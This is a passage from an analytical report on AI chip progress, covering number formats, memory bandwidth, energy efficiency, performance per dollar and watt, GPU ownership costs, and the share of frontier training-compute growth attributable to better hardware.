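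In a large run, the other sources of loss shrink while the loss from low-precision arithmetic remains, so more exact formats become worth the extra computing time. If 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit runs 1.8 times as fast, the fitted formula favours 8 bits throughout for runs above about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter run was more than 40 times that size by the same accounting. Either Nvidia gave up some quality per dollar by using 4-bit arithmetic, or the formula doesn't hold at that scale. The formula was fitted to models below one billion parameters, so it's a weak guide to frontier training, but it is a good reason not to assume that 4 bits will suit every large run.

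Below 4 bits, the evidence is mostly about storing and running models. In a ternary model, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites research in which ternary and 2-bit models were more accurate for their size than 4-bit ones, and lists ternary models of up to 27 billion parameters. But *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a finding that spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching to low-bit weights works better than training at low precision from the start. Models trained this way save memory on a phone or laptop but little training compute. A forecast for training should therefore allow for at most one more halving of precision by 2030, and probably none for the whole network.

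### Matrix instructions

Before a chip can multiply, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, again for a 45-nanometre process. One instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the overhead more thinly:

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
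| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the first row to the last, which gives some support to Dally's factor of 12.5.

There is little more to gain from cutting overhead. Dally said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk that overhead is down to about 11% on current GPUs, so removing all of it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient. Future gains from sparsity are harder to project because it has less of a track record. Dally described several failed attempts to exploit irregular patterns of zeros before Nvidia settled on the fixed two-in-four pattern, and few large language models use even that.

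### Smaller transistors and larger packages

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a die. In the 12 years between the "28-nanometre" process and the "4-nanometre" one, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three. Dally considers this a better measure than the process names, which imply a sevenfold shrink. Performance per watt rose about 10% a year, tripling over the same period.

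Transistor counts have recently grown faster than that. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on the same number of dies. Blackwell's dies were already as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, so most of the increase probably came from higher density. Speed at 16 bits rose by the same factor. With the number format fixed and little instruction overhead left to remove, a new chip is faster mainly because it has more transistors, which also need power to run.

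Chipmakers can add transistors without waiting for a better manufacturing process by joining dies. In the Singapore talk, Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting Blackwell's two dies as one GPU. Larger packages can repeat this gain, and the dies communicate faster than separate chips would. But two dies cost about twice as much as one and use about twice the power, so joining them raises forecasts of speed per chip and has little effect on forecasts of speed per dollar or per watt.

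### Why memory has grown more slowly

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured how server hardware changed over 20 years:

| | Growth every two years | Growth per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 | 73% | 60,000-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 26% | 100-fold |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 | 18% | 30-fold |

The two largest items in Dally's split, matrix instructions and smaller number formats, explain much of the difference. Matrix instructions don't improve memory, and halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter but only halves the bytes the chip has to read. Space also limits the connections to memory, because they run along the edge of a die, and a die's area grows faster than its edge. Memory chips have also become harder to improve. Ma and Patterson note that quadrupling the capacity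 of a single memory die used to take three to six years, while the current fourfold increase will take more than ten.

Stacked memory (HBM) has partly made up for this. Its bandwidth rose 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, the product of three changes. Ma and Patterson list five stacks on the H100 and eight on Rubin, a factor of 1.6. Each Rubin stack has twice as many connections, and each connection runs about 1.8 times as fast. The number of connections per stack had not changed since 2013, so the doubling isn't a trend. Without the doubling, bandwidth would have grown 30% a year instead of 55%.

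Because of this jump, the gap now depends on the number format. Patel and Singh calculate that from the A100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold. Rubin reversed that trend at 16 bits, where the operations needed per byte fell from 295 on the H100 to 208 on Rubin. In each chip's fastest dense format, however, they rose from 591 to 1,823. A forecaster who assumed that memory always falls further behind would have been wrong about 16-bit work over the last four years.

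Several designs could raise bandwidth or capacity again:

- Stacking memory directly on the processor replaces connections along the edge with vertical ones across the whole surface. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls such 3D integration essential. Ma and Patterson estimate two to five times the bandwidth per watt from placing memory and logic this close together, but a stack is harder to cool.
- High-bandwidth flash would hold about ten times as much as HBM at a similar reading speed. It is slow to respond and wears out when rewritten, so it suits model weights and not the key-value cache.
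- On-chip memory (SRAM) is much faster than HBM. The start-up Groq's chip reaches about 80 TB/s, according to Patel and Singh, but holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a large model needs many chips. Nvidia added a Groq-based inference chip to the Rubin platform in March 2026.

Rising memory costs may slow these gains. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 1.35 times as expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, before the shortages of 2026.

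### How far energy use can still fall

Rubin performs 35 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second. At its reported 1,800 to 2,300 watts, it uses 51 to 66 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation. An experimental 5-nanometre Nvidia chip that Dally describes uses about 10.5, roughly a fifth to a sixth as much. But that chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached this efficiency at very low voltage with half of its inputs set to zero. Chips run more slowly at low voltage, so a product would need more silicon to match this efficiency at the same speed. In his 2024 slides, Dally expects about a tenfold further gain from hardware, which seems plausible given this result.

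The physical limit on efficiency is further away. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) combined the minimum energy used by transistor switching, wire charging and leakage. Their central estimate for present chip technology is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. That is 240 to 310 times more efficient than Rubin. If efficiency doubled every three years, the older rate that Epoch AI found, chips would reach this limit in about 24 years. It is too distant to constrain a forecast for 2030, and heat, the cost of silicon and the supply of electricity will matter much sooner.

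Better arithmetic also doesn't reduce the energy needed to read memory. Reading one 4-bit weight from HBM takes hundreds of times the energy Rubin uses for one operation.

### How older forecasts did

In Epoch AI's older trend, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Extending that trend from the H100 in 2022 gives 3.3 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits for 2026. Rubin reaches 4, so the forecast was about 17% too low, which is good for such a simple method. Epoch AI's energy-efficiency trend implies a 2.5-fold gain over the same four years. That was too high for 16 bits, where the actual gain was 1.2- to 1.6-fold, and too low for 8 bits, where it was 2.7- to 3.4-fold.

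In 2023, Dally expected the pace of the previous decade to continue, Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*. That pace, a thousandfold gain in ten years, is a doubling every year, or 16-fold from 2022 to 2026. Speed rose 17.7-fold from the H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, but only 8.8-fold with both chips at 8 bits and fourfold with both at 16 bits. So Dally was right about the headline number, but only because Nvidia moved to a lower-precision number format again.

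Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took a more physical approach in *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They modelled speed from transistor size and the number of cores, and expected progress to stop between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists 0.67 × 10¹⁴ for the H100's generation and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin, which is just inside that range. It's too early to judge the date. The larger problem is using 32-bit speed for AI forecasts, since it only doubled between those two generations while the speeds that matter for AI rose much more.

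### Projecting to 2030

The next calculation starts from Rubin's dense 4-bit speed of 35 petaFLOP/s and extends the growth rates from Dally's 12-year breakdown for another four years. Each row removes one more source of growth.

| Sources that continue | Growth per year | Gain by 2030 | Speed in 2030 (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 103% | 16.9 | 590 |
| All except number formats | 52% | 5.3 | 186 |
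| Process, sparsity and more dies | 23% | 2.3 | 80 |
| Process and more dies | 16% | 1.8 | 64 |
| Process alone | 10% | 1.4 | 50 |

Removing only the gain from number formats cuts the projection by more than two-thirds. The 186 still overstates one source of gain, because it is calculated as if complex instructions will keep contributing as they did before.

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic because Dally's process factor counts only performance per watt, and chips have also become faster by using more power. If the number of dies doubles once more by 2030 and the process adds only Dally's 10% a year, the total gain is 2.9-fold. If the number of dies doubles and transistor density rises as fast as it did from Blackwell to Rubin, the gain is 5.2-fold. These gains would bring speed to about 100 to 180 petaFLOP/s. The growth of 36% to 47% a year found earlier for 16-bit speed gives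 120 to 163 petaFLOP/s, which is within that range.

Nvidia's roadmap is consistent with this pattern. In March 2025 the company announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four dies and 100 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit inference. Rubin has two dies and an advertised 50 petaFLOP/s, so the plan offered no gain per die. Nvidia scheduled the following generation, Feynman, for 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, July 2026) reported that chief executive Jensen Huang called the roadmap intact but didn't address a rumoured delay, from 2027 to 2028, of the Kyber racks designed for Rubin Ultra. Speed per package would double in one year if Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027, but would grow by 41% a year, in line with the trend, if it slips to 2028 with the racks. Roadmap dates are therefore better treated as the earliest likely ones.

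If memory bandwidth grows 26% to 30% a year, it would rise from Rubin's 19.2 TB/s to about 50 TB/s in 2030. Repeating the proportional increase from the H100 to Rubin would bring it to 110 TB/s, but that would probably require doubling the connections per stack again or moving to 3D stacking. For arithmetic, a reasonable central forecast is that a 2030 flagship will run at three to five times Rubin's 4-bit speed. Useful 2-bit arithmetic could roughly double that speed, though so far the evidence that 2-bit arithmetic is useful is much better for running models than for training them.

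## Working out what a dollar and a watt buy

A faster chip is a better buy only if its speed has risen more than its price and power draw, and both have risen a lot. A chart in MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) shows rated power, roughly the most a chip can draw continuously, rising from 300 watts for the P100 to 2,300 for Rubin. Prices have risen similarly.

### The average over all chips sold

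Epoch AI measures performance per dollar across everything sold in a quarter. For each type of chip i, it combines total processing performance (TPP, or speed times bits per number) with the price and the number of units:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought 0.61 trillion bit-operations per second. The table sets that value to 1 and shows results for the last quarter of 2025. Multiplying each chip's performance per dollar by the money spent on it gives the same result as the formula.

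| Chip | Spending (billion dollars) | Performance per dollar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| All | 60.12 | 2.3 | 139.8 |

The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. A trend fitted to all 12 quarters shows growth of 49% a year after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

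Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because the growth came in a burst. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the end of 2025 that move was nearly complete, and the average rose only about 2% in the final quarter. So 49% is a reasonable rate for a period that covers a full change of chip generation, but it could be badly wrong for any single year.

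### How number formats affect the result

Epoch AI also compares the P100 with the GB300, which launched nine years later. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

The 200-fold gain compares 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300 with 16-bit arithmetic on the P100. TPP doesn't fully correct for the difference in precision, because the GB300 scores 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 or 16. With both chips at 16 bits, the speed gain is about 133-fold and the gain per dollar about 25-fold.

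This also affects the 49%, because GB300s took more than half of all spending in the last quarter. Scoring them at 40,000 lowers that quarter's average from 2.3 to 1.9, and lowers growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 31% a year. At that score, a GB300 does about 12% less arithmetic per dollar than a GB200, although it has more memory. A rate nearer 30% is more appropriate for a forecaster who doubts that large training runs will move to 4 bits.

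For inference, the error can go the other way because the formula leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Seller margins

In the table, Google's TPU v6e looks 2.5 times as good a buy as a GB300. Much of that gap comes from the prices used. Nvidia's price includes its profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is the production cost plus the partner's smaller margin.

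Nvidia's chips would look much cheaper on that basis. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80% on the chip. At $6,400, a B200 would deliver about 5.7 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with 3.6 trillion for the TPU v6e. This comparison somewhat favors Nvidia, because Google's figure includes its partner's margin while the B200's excludes research and development. Epoch AI also notes that the B200 is sold mostly inside larger systems, where Nvidia's margin is probably lower.

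An outside company that rents TPUs also pays Google's margin, so it gets less performance per dollar than the table shows. Google has recently begun to sell TPUs directly. Once the data include those sales at market prices, the measured average could fall even if no chip gets worse.

A change in margins can affect performance per dollar as much as a new chip generation. A chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000 at an 80% margin and $16,000 at 60%. That price cut would double performance per dollar, which takes 1.7 years at the trend rate. The growing use of cheaper in-house chips doesn't seem to explain the past trend, because Nvidia's main chips improved by 46% a year between the first and last quarters, faster than the 40% for all chips.

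### The average chip, the best chip and older estimates

The average is the right measure for forecasting how much computing power the industry's spending will buy, but a developer choosing chips today needs the figure for the best chip it can get. The two figures can differ widely early in a chip generation. In the last quarter of 2024, a GB200 scored 1.72, while the average was 1.29 because older Nvidia chips still accounted for about 60% of spending. A year later, the GB300's score was almost equal to the average.

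Older estimates are lower. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that leading chips were improving by 30% a year, and its *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling every 2.1 years, or 39% a year. These figures cover chips as they were released, regardless of which ones buyers chose. One Epoch AI calculation divides the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so it includes server hardware, and adjusts for inflation with an industry price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speed, which misses most of the gain from circuits built for AI. Because these methods differ, the increase to 49% is not evidence that chips began to improve faster.

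### Performance per watt

In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, efficiency would rise 3.8-fold over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. The table shows each chip's dense speed divided by its rated power, in trillions of operations per second per watt. Rubin has two rows because Nvidia offers two default power settings.

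| Chip | Rated watts | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin, lower setting | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin, higher setting | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency grew 5% to 12% a year at 16 bits and 28% to 36% a year at 8 bits. Only users who move from 8 bits to 4 in that period beat the 40% trend. Measured from the V100 in 2017, 16-bit efficiency grew 17% to 20% a year, so about 20% seems a sensible forecast for a fixed format. The 8-bit rate is harder to extrapolate because much of it came from Nvidia's decision to widen the 8-bit and 4-bit circuits but not the 16-bit ones.

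Measured efficiency depends on the job and the age of the software. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared early Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own Blackwell tests in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, using the language model DeepSeek-R1. Rubin produced nearly twice as much text per megawatt as GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as much at 200. Rubin reached the tenfold gain that Nvidia advertised only at about 150 tokens per second and against a GB200 running 2025 software.

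### What a chip costs to own for a year

A chip also needs a server, a network, a building and electricity. To spread a purchase over its life, accountants multiply the price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life in years. For example, a rate of 6.4% over five years gives 0.24, the factor Epoch AI uses for servers in its model of a one-gigawatt data centre. It uses 0.13 for buildings.

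The hardware price in this example comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which used recent purchase orders for GB300 racks. A rack of 72 GPUs cost about $5 million, or $5.68 million installed, and drew up to 140 kilowatts. Each GPU therefore cost about $78,900 installed and drew up to 1.94 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the building and other non-computing costs at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $14,000 per kilowatt.

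| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Installed hardware | $78,900 × 0.24 | $18,900 |
| Building, cooling and power supply | 1.94 kW × $14,000 × 0.13 | $3,500 |
| Electricity | 13,800 kWh × $0.0834 | $1,150 |
| Total | | about $23,600 |

The electricity line uses Epoch AI's assumptions of 71% average use and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. Staff, maintenance and taxes would add a little. The total is about $2.70 an hour, above the $2.36 that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for an owner of GB300s. This is probably because large buyers get better prices than the buyers who placed the small orders in Data Gravity's sample.

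Electricity is only 5% of the total, so doubling its price would add only about 5%. The chip's lifetime matters much more. A three-year life raises the yearly cost by 46%, and a seven-year life lowers it by 19%. Idle time also raises the cost of each hour of actual use, which Data Gravity calculates at $2.56 if the rack is busy 90% of the time and $3.84 at 60%.

The GPUs make up about half of the yearly cost. If Nvidia halved their price and nothing else changed, the total would fall by a quarter, and a dollar of yearly spending would buy a third more computing. Someone forecasting from chip prices alone would expect a dollar to buy twice as much.

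### Rubin's gain per dollar

In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning a GPU at $1.84 an hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. Rubin therefore has to do 1.5 times the work of a GB300, or 1.9 times the work of a GB200, to break even. Dividing the gains per GPU by those ratios gives the gains per dollar:

| Measure | Per GPU, over GB200 | Per dollar | Per GPU, over GB300 | Per dollar |
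|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 8-bit speed | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit dense speed | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Typical MLPerf training test | up to 2.6 | up to 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

On the typical training test, Rubin so far gives only about 6% more performance per dollar than GB300, though that lead will probably grow as its software matures. For anyone still training at 16 bits, arithmetic remains cheaper on a GB200.

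The chip-price measure should rise faster, because it counts gains in 4-bit speed. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's capital cost per GPU about 45% above GB300's. If the chip's own price rises by the same proportion, Rubin will offer 1.6 times the GB300's TPP per dollar. If the industry average rises by that factor from its level at the end of 2025, it will grow 37% a year if the switch to the new generation is complete by mid-2027, or 27% a year if it takes until the end of 2027. So 30% to 40% looks like a better forecast for the next year or so than 49%.

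### When power is the limit

Power can limit a buyer even though it is cheap, because new supply takes time. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. At the prices above, $1 billion buys about 12,700 installed GB300s, which need 28 megawatts including cooling. A buyer with less than 28 megawatts per $1 billion of hardware will run out of power before money, and should compare chips by work per megawatt.

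By the same arithmetic, a 100-megawatt site holds about 45,000 GB300s. NVIDIA says that it can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs if built to NVIDIA's design. Each Rubin GPU trains 1.6 times as fast as a GB300, so the Rubin site does 1.4 times the work for 1.3 times the cost. The gain in work per dollar is small, but the gain in work per megawatt is large for a developer that can't get more power.

The result depends heavily on how much power Rubin racks draw. Data Gravity expects racks of this class to approach 250 kilowatts. At that level, the site would hold only about 25,000 Rubin GPUs and do 10% less training work than with GB300s. Owners have some control over this because software sets each chip's power limit. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less, and that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their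 GPUs below full power. Rubin's 1,800-watt row is the better guide for a buyer short of power.

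## Working out how much of training growth comes from better chips

Developers have used much of the gain in computing per dollar and per watt for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than chip performance. The rest of the growth comes from using more chips and running them for longer. Separating these factors gives a first estimate of what better chips contribute, though the answer depends on whether the comparison holds the number of chips, power or money fixed.

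### The four factors

Training compute is a product:

C = N × S × T × U

N is the number of chips, S is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, T is the duration in seconds, and U is the fraction of that peak speed the chips achieve.

The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. At peak 16-bit speed, those chips would have done 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so U comes out at 57%. That is well above the 40% that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assume for large runs in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). xAI may have done some training at 8 bits, or the estimates may be off, since they rest on vague public statements.

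### Epoch AI's split since 2018

Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. The intervals below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the log shares are calculated as in Dally's breakdown of chip speed.

| Factor | Growth per year | Interval | Natural logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
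| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65 | | 1.294 | 100% |

For speed per chip, the share is 0.344 ÷ 1.294, or 27%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found by fitting training compute directly. Many developers publish only some of the figures, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Using 4.17 as the total lowers the chips' share to 24% and leaves 9% of the growth unexplained. Most of that 9% could come from better utilisation, which rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data, but Epoch AI considered this too weak to include.

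### How firm the 27% is

Setting speed per chip to the bottom of its interval and the other two factors to the top gives a share of 21%. The reverse gives 35%. The three factors are unlikely to all be at these extremes, so the true range is probably narrower.

Epoch AI got similar results for the top 5, 10 or 15 models, although the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth in the top 5 instead of 40%. Starting the analysis in 2017 raised the estimated growth in speed per chip to 1.6-fold a year, which would bring chip speed's share of training growth to about a third if the other rates stayed the same. Chip speed rises in steps as developers move from one generation to the next, but a stepped trend gave nearly the same yearly rate as a smooth one.

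The total growth rate is less certain. The 2024 analysis behind the four- to fivefold estimate left out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI used each chip's speed in the number format that the developer trained in, or the most likely format if the developer hadn't said. The 1.41 figure therefore includes gains from moving to lower precision, and a switch to 4-bit training would count as an increase in chip speed.

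### How better hardware raises the number of chips

Adding chips to a training run helps only if they can exchange results quickly enough. Utilisation (U) held steady or rose slightly as clusters grew, so networks and software must have improved too. With 2018 network links, a cluster of 100,000 chips would spend much of its time waiting, and U would fall as the number of chips (N) rose. The split counts all the benefit of these improvements as growth from the number of chips.

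Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Achieves Record Training Scale With 8,192 GPUs* describes one such improvement, in which switches join the GPUs in a rack into a single pool of computing power and memory. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which have to send each token to the GPU that holds the right part of the model.

Measured speed can also rise when peak speed doesn't. NVIDIA reports that 256 GB300 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 trillion operations per second each, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results for the GB200. Both chips have an 8-bit peak of 5,000 trillion, so utilisation rose from 12% to 33% of that peak. Much of the gain probably came from software, because GB300 systems were at most 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems in the same MLPerf round.

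If a quarter of the growth in chip numbers, measured in logarithms, depended on better memory and links, hardware's share would rise from 27% to 37%. If half did, the share would be 47%. These fractions are assumptions, and there are two reasons to doubt the higher one. Summit, a US government supercomputer, already linked 27,648 V100s at the start of 2019, though mainly for scientific work. Pilz and colleagues also find that the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Developers could apparently have used more chips in a single run than they did, so links were probably not the main limit.

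### How much is higher spending

Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of AI supercomputers mainly to investment, but the share credited to better chips depends on how the growth is split. In their data on the ten fastest systems at each date from 2019 to 2025, total speed grew 2.5-fold a year because the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold. By this split, better chips account for half of the growth.

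Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year over the same period, so speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.9). By this split, higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth and better speed per dollar for 30%. The two results differ because newer chips cost more, so a developer that replaces each old chip with a newer one gets faster hardware but also spends more.

Adding Epoch AI's trend in duration gives a split of training compute by money:

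| Factor | Growth per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | 1.9 | 48% |
| Speed per dollar | 1.3 | 20% |
| Duration | 1.53 | 32% |

Epoch AI's current trends lead to a similar estimate. Training compute grows fivefold a year and training cost grows 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold, which is 22% of the total growth on a log scale.

Power data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity 17-fold, so more efficient chips explain about 20% of the growth in computing capacity. These figures cover everything OpenAI runs, not only training.

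Better chips account for roughly a quarter of training growth if the measure is speed per chip, and a fifth if it is speed per dollar or per watt. The lower figure is the better guide to what would happen if chips stopped improving and budgets kept growing at the same rate. But budgets might not keep growing, because cheaper computing makes a large run easier to justify, and part of the rise in spending may be a response to better chips.

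### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. As a rough check, growth from GPT-3 (May 2020, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) to Grok 4 (July 2025) was 4.3-fold a year, near the lower end of the interval. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the largest runs are still on trend.

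Data centres are easier to observe because they show up in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. This estimate is based on ten sites or expansions, and simulating errors in the data gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100 equivalents, 8-bit) |
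|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. The lack of a new record in early 2027 therefore wouldn't be evidence of a lasting slowdown.

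Better chips also contribute to this growth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second at 946, but Colossus 2 has more computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt.

A data centre can be larger or smaller than a training cluster. Its owner may divide it among many jobs, and a developer can spread one run over several sites, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Still, if the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and runs get 1.4 times as long, compute grows 4.6-fold, close to the observed trend.

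### Why very long runs don't pay

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because a developer that starts a very long run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better hardware and algorithms (Epoch AI, *The Longest Training Run*).

Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years. A longer run does more work, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined rate g (the sum of the logarithms of their yearly growth), the result is proportional to:

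L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. In its latest version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumes that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms add a further threefold gain each year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Better algorithms account for most of g, so if chips stopped improving altogether, the best length would be only about two months longer.

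The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length:

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Nine months is therefore a soft limit. A one-year run loses little progress, but a two-year run gives up more than half of what the developer could have had. Developers also have reason to stop well short of nine months, because a three-month run gets two-thirds of the result for about a third of the chip time.

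Growing budgets shorten the best length for a training run further, because developers who wait also have more money to spend. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* lists a limit of 5.4 months when hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI now gives this estimate less weight because developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

Training runs have grown 40% longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a US electricity research institute written with Epoch AI, expects run length to grow more gradually, by 10% to 20% a year.

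### What happens when duration stops growing

Removing duration from the 2018 split leaves 1.41 × 1.69, or 2.4-fold growth a year. The next table repeats the calculation for the fivefold trend, assuming speed per chip still grows 1.41-fold. It attributes the remaining growth to the number of chips, so that figure includes any change in utilisation.

| Case | Total growth per year | Speed per chip | Number of chips | Duration |
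|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | 3.65 | 27% | 41% | 33% |
| Same, duration fixed | 2.4 | 40% | 60% | – |
| Since 2020 | 5.0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Same, duration fixed | 3.6 | 27% | 73% | – |
| Same, with more chips to make up for it | 5.0 | 21% | 79% | – |

The chips' share of growth rises when training runs stop getting longer, because total growth falls while the chips improve no faster than before. The larger share is easy to mistake for faster hardware progress. Total growth matters more for forecasting training compute. Over four years, growth of 5.0 times a year multiplies compute by 625, while growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies it by about 160.

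Epoch AI reached a similar result directly. It calculated how much compute each frontier model would have used if its hardware had run for one year. That figure grew 3.2-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold for actual training compute.

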